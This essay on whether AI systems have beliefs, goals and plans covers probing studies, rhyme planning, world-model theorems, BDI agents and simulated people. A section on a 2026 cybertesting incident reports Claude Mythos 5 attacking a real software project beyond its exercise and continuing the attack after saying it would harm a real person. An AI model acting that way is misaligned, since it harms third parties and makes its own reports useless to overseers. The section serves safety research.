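Some critics propose that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else, whereas the pattern disappears when the input does. Others propose that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that folk psychology requires that one belief can be active while another is idle, which these dispositions don't allow because the same weights underlie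 them all.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, beliefs will turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They thought it was too early to tell whether the networks were a good account. They also conceded that the discovery of a hidden code, in which the network did store sentences separately, would seriously undermine their argument. On Dennett's view the argument fails even without such a code, because beliefs need not be separate things in the head.

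### Reading beliefs from a network's activity

Researchers have since developed ways to look for such codes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes thought logging as a long-term goal for this work. A thought logger would use an AI system's internal state to list the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For the route-planning assistant on Ana's phone, the log might include "Goal: Ana arrives by nine" and "Belief (80 per cent): the line is closed".

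Identifying a network's beliefs and goals takes more than finding the right concepts in it. If the concepts "line" and "closed" are both active, the network may be representing the line as closed or as not closed. Even the thought "the line is closed" could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

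The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. To look for a belief about Ana's line, a researcher would give a language model many short stories, in half of which the line is closed, and record its activations *h* (a list of numbers) for each one. The probe then learns weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this formula as accurate as possible:

P(line closed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

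If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain information about the line. Researchers combine probes with interventions to find out whether the model also uses that information. Chalmers describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the positions of the black and white pieces from the network's activity. When the researchers altered the activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information about the pieces to choose its moves.

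Probes can also detect what a model represents about somebody else's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang used stories in which a character may miss a change that the reader knows about. They could read from a model's activity both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes had found changed how well the model answered questions about false beliefs. A model reading about Ana might therefore represent "the line is open" separately from "Ana thinks the line is closed". Tracking Ana's belief is not the same as having a belief of its own, however, and the "self" in the title refers to the point of view of a reader who knows what happened.

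In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a language model believes a statement. One type of probe learns from statements labelled true or false. It did well on statements like those in its training but often failed when the researchers added "not". A probe that had found the model's belief about Paris should work on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Another type learns without labels, by looking for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Many features other than truth meet that condition, and these probes also did poorly.

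The underlying difficulty is that other properties correlate with truth in the training examples, so a probe might instead detect whether a statement is widely accepted or resembles sentences in an encyclopedia. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

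Chalmers adds that training a probe requires knowing which statements are true, which is easy for a board game but much harder for ordinary life. Standard probes also look for one statement at a time, so they can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame the one-statement limit by using one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match each name with its country. They could then read off statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

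Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-describes the first network's activity using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It does not require a list of statements. The largest one in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge repeatedly. However, such features mostly correspond to concepts, and a record of which concepts were active would not show what the model believed about the bridge.

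Some experiments come close to a test that was never run on Ramsey and colleagues' small network. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled its activity for the tower's name until it no longer gave that answer, then restored the original activity one part at a time to see which parts brought "Paris" back. Those parts included a layer in the middle of the network. After the researchers adjusted such a layer, the model's answers placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

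The researchers had changed something like a single belief, but narrower than a belief as folk psychology understands it. The travel advice suggests that the change affected more than one sentence. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower, which a person who believed that the tower was in Rome could easily do.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

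A language model may plan ahead even though it produces text one word (or part of a word) at a time. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. When they gave it a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

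When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". The word at the end had therefore influenced the words before it, as one would expect of a plan.

This kind of plan has some of the properties Bratman requires of intentions. The model selects an end and then has to produce words that lead to it, just as Ana, once she has decided to take the bus, has to find her way to the stop. The experiment does not show that the model resists reconsidering, or that choosing "rabbit" keeps it from considering other endings. The plan also lasts for only one line, whereas Ana's intention to keep taking the bus may last for days.

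### What competent behaviour implies

Some evidence about beliefs and goals requires no access to a system's internals. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, meaning the probability of each result of each action in each situation. They also proved that one can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

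The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose Ana's bus is on time 70 per cent of the time. An assistant's first action commits it to one of two goals for the next ten rides, either that the bus is on time for at most *k* of them or that it is on time for more than *k*.

| *k* | Chance of *k* or fewer | Chance of more than *k* | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
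| 7 | 62% | 38% | 7 or fewer |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | 8 or fewer |

A perfectly competent assistant switches its choice between six and seven. An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the bus is on time about 65 to 74 per cent of the time. More rides would narrow the range. The estimate is rougher for an agent that makes some mistakes, but it improves as the agent's success rate approaches the best possible and as the goals get longer.

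The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other and always sees which one it is in. The agent must also do nearly as well as possible on every goal in the range, including those that require long sequences of steps. Richens and colleagues show that the result does not hold for agents that are good only at single-step goals, so a system can do well at such goals without a recoverable world model.

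The theorem assumes that the agent always knows the current situation, so it doesn't cover beliefs like Ana's about whether the line is closed, which she can't see from home and may be wrong about. It supports attributing beliefs, in Dennett's sense, about how the world works. It doesn't establish that the agent stores its world model as separate items, so Fodor's question remains open.

For goals, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that also fits Dennett's approach, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, published in 2024. They take a possible goal and use an exponential choice rule like the one in inverse planning to predict what an agent with that goal would do. They then calculate how much better the prediction is than chance. For a repeated choice between *k* options, the score is

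largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(action | goal, β) + ln k]

If the goal is unknown, the score is based on whichever goal in a range best predicts the agent's behaviour. A score of zero means that no goal in the range predicts it better than chance.

Suppose four commuters choose between a train and a bus. The train is quicker on half of the mornings and the bus on the other half, and the slower one always takes 15 minutes longer. With two options, the highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

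| Commuter | Score for "arrive sooner" | Score for "travel by train" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the quicker route | 0.69 | 0 |
| Takes the quicker route nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the train | 0 | 0.69 |

The commuter in the last row might love trains or might just have a habit, and the score can't distinguish the two. The score also depends on whether the researcher thought to include "travel by train" among the possible goals, and it doesn't remove the identifiability problem. The measure is better suited to comparing how strongly systems pursue a goal that someone already suspects they have.

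### A belief that made no difference

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers reason to test an explanation based on belief. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was running an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious of these, it attacked a real software project.

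The model had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. That suggests a simple belief-and-goal explanation, in which the model wanted to complete the exercise and believed the project was part of it. At first, nobody knew whether this was right. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers were unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional test.

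If the explanation is right, good evidence that the project is real should stop the attack, much as changing `line(closed)` to `line(open)` makes Ana's program take the train. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

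They let the model continue the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They did 25 runs for each of nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces.

The model's answers changed as expected. With about four additions, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. However, its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions.

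When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. Even three is alarming, but the drop shows that the model was not ignoring the summary. The instruction usually stopped it, even though facts that should have led to the same decision had not.

The result counts against the simple explanation, at least if the model's answers reveal the belief it acts on. Several other explanations in terms of beliefs and goals remain:

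- **The belief changed with the situation.** The model may have accepted that the maintainer was real when answering a question but not while working on the task. When the researchers put a question about the maintainer after every turn, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.
- **The belief was idle.** The model may have had the information and not used it when choosing what to do. Ramsey and colleagues give a human example, in which someone who has long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator keeps searching the bedroom.
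- **The goal outweighed the belief.** The model may have recognised the harm and given more weight to finishing the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation close to the first of these, which they call motivated reasoning. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability does not explain them. They found no equally bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to training details that could confirm this.

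There is also evidence for the idle belief. Across the models tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked contained written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered such harm. But written reasoning can leave out what decided the action, so the lack of any mention of harm doesn't prove that the model failed to consider it.

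The maintainer in these replays really was simulated, so a model that noticed this and attacked would have been acting on a true belief. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their analysis because it so often recognised simulations. They think the problem was too small in Mythos 5 to affect the main findings. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

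Mythos 5 was not the only model whose answers conflicted with its behaviour. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict was clear in just three models. Anyone who treats a model's answers as its beliefs would therefore attribute different beliefs to it depending on how the question was worded.

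So many explanations are available that the claim that the model acted on beliefs and goals could be defended whatever it did. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct, because the researchers changed the evidence in the summary, whereas a BDI programmer can change the belief itself. A closer equivalent would be to find the activity in Mythos 5 that represents the maintainer as real and strengthen it while the model is working on the task. If the attack stopped, the belief had been missing or too weak when the model acted. If the model's answers changed but it carried on attacking, it would be using the activity to answer questions about the maintainer but not to decide what to do.

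## From a model of the mind to a design for AI

Even if psychologists showed that people store beliefs, goals and plans much as a BDI agent does, a developer would still need a reason to build AI the same way. Some features of human thinking solve problems that machines also face, while others come from limits that machines don't share.

Committing to a plan saves time for any agent that has to think while the world changes. It helped the Tileworld robots, although nobody meant them to resemble people. But if the route-planning assistant on Ana's phone could recall only one fact at a time, as in ACT-R, it would find worse routes.

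The same limit might improve a program that simulates Ana, because she does forget things on the way to work. Whether to copy people therefore depends on whether the system has to simulate them, work with them or only do a task well.

### Simulating people

The argument for copying people is strongest for simulations of people, because these are supposed to resemble them. A town council that wants to know how residents would react to higher bus fares might ask a language model to answer as each of a thousand invented residents. Li and colleagues argue in a position paper that such answers can sound plausible but still be a poor guide to how real people think.

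Li and colleagues make three main criticisms of people simulated with language models. First, the models reduce groups to stereotypes, so simulated people of the same race and sex all sound alike. Second, simulated people agree too easily. In an example about flood insurance, simulated rural residents, planners and low-income renters all back the same subsidy, and nobody mentions displaced tenants or lost income from land. Third, simulated people don't change their minds sensibly. If they hear that the local community would run a surveillance scheme, they tend to only reword their previous opinion. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of stored beliefs about what causes what.

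The proposed alternative, Generative Minds (GenMinds), starts with a language model interviewing someone about why they hold a view and what they think affects what. A program turns the answers into a graph. Each node is a concept, such as privacy, and each arrow is an influence the person described, with a sign and a degree of confidence. Short chains of arrows can recur across topics, so GenMinds could use someone's explanations of their views on housing density and public transport to simulate their response to a plan to build flats near stations.

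In the paper's worked example, a person says that more transparency about surveillance would help reduce crime and would make people worry less about privacy. To simulate a new transparency rule, the program sets transparency to "high" and follows the arrows. The probability that the person worries about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

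A graph like this is open to checks that a chatbot's opinion is not. If opposition depended only on the worry about privacy, its probability would be

P(oppose) = a × P(worry) + b × (1 − P(worry))

where a and b are the chances of opposing surveillance with and without the worry. When P(worry) falls by 0.4, P(oppose) falls by 0.4 × (a − b), which can't be more than 0.4. In the example it falls by 0.5, so transparency must also reduce opposition in some other way, presumably through the belief about crime. A researcher could go back and ask the person whether that is right.

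Li and colleagues answer several objections, including the one about rationalising discussed earlier. Another is that any large simulation has to generalise about groups. They accept this, but want the generalisations to reflect how age, race, class and other circumstances combine to shape people's beliefs. A third is that real people contradict themselves, so a simulation shouldn't demand coherence. They reply that these contradictions have causes, and that a good simulation would reproduce the conditions in which a contradiction persists or disappears.

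That reply is reasonable, but their own graphs would have difficulty meeting the standard because they contain no loops. Ana might avoid the bus because she distrusts it, and distrust it because she rarely takes it. The graphs also record what people say influences them, so the shoppers who chose between identical stockings would have drawn no arrow from position to choice, even though position affected what they chose.

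The surveillance figures illustrate the method and don't record a change in anyone's opinion. Li and colleagues outline a benchmark, RECAP, for testing whether simulated beliefs change as people's do, but they leave open whether a GenMinds agent would do better on it than an ordinary language model.

Some of the same researchers later measured how well ordinary language models predict changes of mind. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning and asked how new circumstances would affect their opinions. The best model's predictions were close enough to count as correct 68.6 per cent of the time. People who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time, although that figure comes from only 13 people.

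The models' main fault was failing to predict that an opinion would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change 49 per cent of the time, but it got the direction of changes right 89 per cent of the time. This supports the criticism that simulated people stick to their previous opinions. However, *HugAgent*'s main comparison includes no agent with a GenMinds graph, so it doesn't test whether adding one would fix the problem. In a similar test on online debates, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that six models could reproduce people's changes of mind only under specific conditions, if at all.

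Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, come closest to testing the remedy. They used records of what people did during major wildfires in the United States. Their model represents six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", and each can strengthen or weaken the others as news arrives. A language model interprets the news, and the rest of the system learns from people's actions without using their stated beliefs.

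Using Qwen3-32B, one of the language models tested, the system predicted 92 per cent of people's intermediate actions and 95 per cent of their final decisions about evacuating. The language model alone predicted 31 and 69 per cent, and its published scores for the final decision are exactly those of a program that gives everyone the same answer. For most of the six beliefs, the system's estimates also matched people's later reports better than rival methods did.

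This is encouraging for belief graphs, but the system was trained on evacuees' decisions, while the language model alone was only prompted. The main comparison did not include a language model trained on the same decisions without a graph, so the training might account for much of the difference.

### Digital twins

A rival approach gives a language model far more information about each person and lets it determine which details matter. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that these "digital twins" don't yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

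The most detailed figures come from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Then 1,784 people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The researchers calculated accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

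If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model that knows nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model given 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model given all the answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

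The extra answers improved the correlation without making the twins noticeably more accurate. For example, suppose Ana rates her trust in the railway at 2, and a neighbour of the same age and income rates it at 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model with all their answers might predict 3 for Ana and 5 for the neighbour. The second model gets the order right, but each of its predictions is still one point off.

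The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the demographic version's answers than to the real person's. The twins were also too rational. They tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people they imitated didn't. They showed the usual human preference for a preselected option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the training text described the well-known result. Using Centaur instead of GPT-4.1 made the twins worse.

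*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports related problems with simulated survey respondents, who exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

In another study, richer information about each person reduced many of these distortions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. On questions from a long-running social survey, simulations based on demographic details were right 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Adding the interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8 per cent. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later,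 they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

The additional information also roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including stereotyped links between opinions and too little variety. Park and colleagues gave the simulated people no belief structure, so the flattening that GenMinds is meant to correct comes partly from descriptions with too little detail.

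The eighth distortion, excessive rationality, did not improve. In games played for real money, simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most, and predicting the average choice for every player was at least as accurate. An explicit belief-goal-plan design would not obviously fix this, because simulated players built this way would also choose sensible ways to reach their goals. The design would also need to include habits, mistakes or other motives.

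### Working with people

A system can cooperate well with people without thinking as they do. Ana needs to know what her assistant is assuming, correct it when it is wrong, and count on it to do what it said it would do. This is easier if the assistant stores its assumptions and commitments as items she can read.

Ana could add a fact to an older knowledge-based program, and the program would keep it for later reasoning. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a language model by itself has no equivalent. If Ana tells it that the number 7 no longer stops at her office, it can use this information for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. Changing the weights takes further training, which is expensive and may affect other behaviour. So, for purely practical reasons, developers save facts outside the network and add them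 to the model's input when they seem relevant, which in effect gives the model a small belief store.

The usual case for BDI agents is similarly practical. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* cites work by Bordini and colleagues, who credit the design with robust and flexible behaviour, quick modular development, and programs that people can understand and verify. These advantages don't depend on human minds working the same way.

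A readable record of a system's beliefs helps its supervisors only if the record controls what the system does. Claude Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out, so a log of its answers would have misled anyone supervising it. Developers can test a language model's belief store as they would a BDI program's, by changing one entry and checking whether the system acts differently. Chen and colleagues ran a test like this and found that changing the beliefs in their graph changed the actions it predicted.

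The assistant must also estimate what Ana believes and wants. Combining a language model with explicit inverse planning can help with this, but it doesn't determine how the assistant should make its own decisions. The assistant could represent Ana's goals explicitly and still use a trained network to choose her route.

### Building capable systems

If the aim is capability, resemblance to people has no value in itself. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but eventually holds it back, and that general methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning, work better in the end. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also thought the contents of minds are far too complex for researchers to describe in simple terms.

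The history of expert systems fits this argument. Bădică and colleagues describe MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections at least as well as human experts. Such programs failed when a question fell outside their rules, and collecting more rules from experts by hand was too slow. BDI plan libraries have the same weakness. Ana's program, for example, fails when neither trains nor buses are running.

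The most capable agents are now language models that write their plans as text and revise them as they work. The evaluation group METR tracks their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes about half the time. Time horizons have grown fast. The agents' written plans guide later steps, as intentions do, but nothing forces the model to follow them, whereas a BDI interpreter carries out its stored plan unless another rule intervenes.

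Sutton's argument counts more heavily against hand-written plans than against storing beliefs and plans separately. A developer could keep the separate stores and let a learned model fill them. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, argue that language models need such a structure for long tasks because their errors build up. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success and nothing corrects the failures, the chance of completing 30 steps is

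0.9³⁰ = 0.04

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it fixed half of them, each step would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the whole task 21 per cent of the time. If it fixed nine in ten, the whole task would succeed 74 per cent of the time. This is a good argument for checking work, but the checks need not involve beliefs, desires or intentions. Lawton and colleagues also say that larger models won't solve the problem, but that claim is hard to reconcile with how fast time horizons have grown.

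### Which part the language model fills

A language model could take over several jobs in Ana's program. It could turn the message "no trains till Thursday, sorry!" into `line(closed)`. It could match a plan for "when the railway isn't running" to that belief, even though the words differ. Or it could write the missing plan for the bicycle in the hall. Each change would make the program less rigid but harder to read.

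NatBDI uses a language model to match plans to beliefs. People write the plans in a restricted form of English, and the model checks whether the agent's current beliefs, which are also sentences, satisfy a plan's condition. When no plan fits, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the action. According to Lawton and colleagues, 13 hand-written plans made the agent perform substantially better than reinforcement learning alone on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. This result favours the structured agent over an unstructured learner, but the plans also supplied human knowledge of the tasks, and a reinforcement learner is a much weaker baseline than today's language-model agents.

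Lawton and colleagues, at the University of Utah, have the language model do nearly every job in their agent. One of their test questions asks how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to reach the Moon at his marathon pace. The model records what kind of problem this is, sets a goal and writes a plan to look up the distance and the pace, divide one by the other and round the result. The steps refer to "numerator" and "denominator" instead of the Moon and Kipchoge, so the agent can reuse the plan to work out how long a snail would take to cross the Sahara.

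Ordinary code stores these items, runs the steps in order and checks each one. The simplest check tests only whether the agent has recorded a value. It doesn't require the language model to judge anything, but it would also pass if the agent had looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace.

With a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the agent answered five of 53 questions correctly (9.4 per cent), whether or not it started with plans saved from earlier runs. It got seven right (13.2 per cent) when it could try each question several times and revise its plan after a wrong answer. These figures only compare versions of the BDI agent, so they don't show whether the BDI structure improved the language model's performance.

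Zuppiroli and colleagues' BDI ontology provides a fixed vocabulary for describing an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions and the links between them. A language model can use this vocabulary to produce descriptions that other programs can read and check, but the vocabulary does not choose actions.

Ron Sun bases his argument for CLARION, a cognitive architecture he developed, on dual-process theories from psychology. These divide human thinking into quick, intuitive processes that people can't easily put into words and slower, explicit reasoning. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun likens language models to the intuitive processes and proposes combining them with explicit symbolic reasoning. CLARION already has both. Neural networks produce its intuitive responses, and when a response works well, the system can turn it into an explicit rule, which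 it later broadens or narrows based on results. A CLARION model of Ana could turn left at the corner out of habit and also hold a rule about what to do when the line closes.

| Design | What the learned part does | What stays explicit | Comparison without the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatBDI | Matches plans to beliefs, and acts when no plan fits | Beliefs and hand-written plans | Better than reinforcement learning alone |
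| Utah agent | Extracts beliefs, chooses and writes plans, carries out steps | Stored beliefs and plans, the order of steps, simple checks | Reported scores compare only versions of the agent |
| Wildfire belief graph | Interprets news, and learns how beliefs affect one another and actions | Six named beliefs and the links between them | Better than a language model that had only a prompt |
| CLARION with a language model | Supplies intuitive responses | Rules and symbolic reasoning | None, because Sun's paper is an argument and not an experiment |

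CLARION has an advantage over plain BDI as a model of people because it has room for habits. Using it as a design for AI requires the further premise that machines also benefit from separating habit from explicit reasoning. People may reason explicitly only some of the time because it is slow and tiring for them, which would be no reason to separate the two processes in a machine. A single language model can already answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Sun could reply that this written reasoning sometimes leaves out what decided the answer, whereas the rules CLARION applies do affect its behaviour. That would support using explicit rules in systems that people have to check, whether or not people have two kinds of thinking.
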